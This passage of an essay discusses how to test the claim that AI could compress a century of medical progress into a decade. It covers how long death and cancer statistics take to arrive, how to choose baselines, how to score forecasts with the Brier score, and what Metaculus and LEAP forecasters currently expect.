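Official data arrive well after the deadline. The US government published final death data for 2024 on 29 January 2026, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Provisional data come sooner. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gave figures for 2025 in July 2026, using 99.9% of that year's death records. If the test decade ended in December 2036, the judges could give a provisional verdict on deaths in mid-2037 and a final one in early 2038.

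Counts of new cancer cases take longer to compile. The newest figures available in January 2026 were for 2022, so figures for 2036 would arrive around January 2040. Early counts also miss cases that doctors report late. Siegel and colleagues found that adjusting for these delays raised the 2022 leukaemia rate by 13%. Without this adjustment, any test based on new cases would show a fall that had not happened.

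### What would have happened anyway

A milestone is useful only if it is much more likely to be met when the claim is true than when it is false. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that regulators would approve a cancer therapy based on nanoparticles by 2041. If a compressed century would raise that chance to 95%, meeting the milestone would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If a milestone had a 2% chance without a compressed century and 60% with one, meeting it would multiply the odds by 30. "Better treatment of most other ailments" is close to the first kind of milestone, since deaths from heart disease, as Amodei notes, have already fallen by over 50%.

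Overall death rates can also fall sharply for unrelated reasons. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the US rate fell by almost 4% in 2024 and by another 4.6% in 2025, to a record low. Deaths from accidents, a category that includes most drug overdoses, fell by 17% over the two years. Anyone measuring AI's effect from 2024 onward could have credited AI with the lower death rate.

Forecasts of a world without powerful AI can supply the baseline. The simplest method is to extend the trend, which gives a 14% fall in the US cancer death rate over ten years. Epidemiologists can instead model smoking, obesity and other causes, as the global cancer study does. A panel can also forecast the same quantity twice, assuming slow AI progress and then rapid progress. Ordinary forecasts are less suitable because they already include whatever effects forecasters expect from AI. Examples are the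 century-long forecasts of 30 measures of human progress that Metaculus began collecting in 2022 for the statistics website Our World in Data.

Baselines can be badly wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer incidence to increase by 2040 but not mortality* reports an older projection that yearly US cancer deaths would fall from 568,000 in 2020 to 410,000 in 2040. A straight line between the two gives about 528,000 deaths in 2025, but the provisional count was 622,832. A decade of real progress could look like failure when measured against that projection. Organisers should record several baselines now and drop the least accurate ones when the measurement period starts.

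A baseline also lets the judges give credit for partial success. If the US cancer death rate fell by half in ten years, the prediction of a 78% fall would be wrong, but the decade would still have brought 46 years of progress at the recent pace. The judges should report both results.

### Scoring the forecasts

People who disagree about the claim can each give a probability for every milestone. The Brier score then measures how far off they were:

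Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasters get their lowest expected score by giving the probability they believe. For example, a person who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 0%.

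Suppose a supporter of the claim gives each of ten milestones a 60% chance and a sceptic gives each 5%. If three come true, the sceptic narrowly wins by 0.27 to 0.30, where a lower score is better. If four come true, the supporter wins by 0.28 to 0.36. The supporter can win even though most of the milestones failed, which is another reason to publish the result of each one. Ten milestones that all depend on the same AI are also much less informative than ten independent tests.

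Mathematics already has an example of a milestone that can be checked. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, so those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Some panelists had given low numbers because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which means they were forecasting the award while others were forecasting the proof.

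### What forecasters expect

Most existing forecasts of medical progress are far more cautious than Amodei's. In June 2026, the 27 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the US go down* put the chance of a fall of 50% or more before 2051 at 47%. Counting from 2025, halving the rate by then would take a fall of 2.7% a year, nearly twice the recent pace but far below the 14% a year that a compressed century would require.

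LEAP's experts expect AI to make a large difference, but over decades. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. At the pace expected with slow AI progress, deaths would take about 105 years from 2023 to fall to that level, so the experts expect rapid AI progress to bring roughly a century of progress in 27 years. They expect US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. In 2025 the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 45% in 2040.

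Amodei also predicts that everyday experience could get much better. The closest regular measure of this is a survey that asks people worldwide to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025, and LEAP's forecasters expect at most a slight rise by 2040, however fast AI advances.

The most optimistic forecast concerns life extension. The estimate for Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension?* rose from 35% in January 2025, with 49 forecasters, to 65% in November, with 88. With so few forecasters, newcomers may have caused much of the change.

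Biologists have said less about the list. McCarty replied to the essay but left clinical trials and human disease aside, arguing that slow, expensive experiments and poor data would hold AI back well before that stage. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium without trying it. McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell", an accurate computer model of a real cell. This suggests an earlier milestone in which a model has to predict which of 1,000 genes will produce working proteins in bacteria before a laboratory transfers them. The results would be available long before any cancer statistics.

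### Outcomes that nobody listed

A list of milestones can miss progress that its author didn't foresee. A list of medical goals for the late 20th century, written in 1975, could not have included treating HIV, because doctors did not identify AIDS until 1981. Amodei's list of outcomes leaves out regrowing damaged tissue, which he mentions only in a footnote of possible discoveries.

Listing outcomes instead of methods helps cover advances that nobody foresaw. "Cures for most genetic disease" would have covered CRISPR treatments even if whoever wrote the list had never heard of CRISPR. Overall death rates also reflect any advance that saves lives, predicted or not, but they miss advances that only make life better. For those, a panel could choose the most important unlisted advances at the end of the decade and compare them with advances from earlier decades that were missing from lists made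 at the time. This brings back some of the hindsight that a fixed list avoids, so the panel's verdict should be kept separate from the list's score.

Unforeseen advances would not count toward Amodei's specific predictions. If cancer and Alzheimer's were as deadly as ever after ten years of powerful AI, his list would have failed even if doctors could regrow hearts. The broader claim of a century of biological progress could still be true, but its supporters would have to show that the unlisted advances were as valuable as the listed ones that didn't happen.
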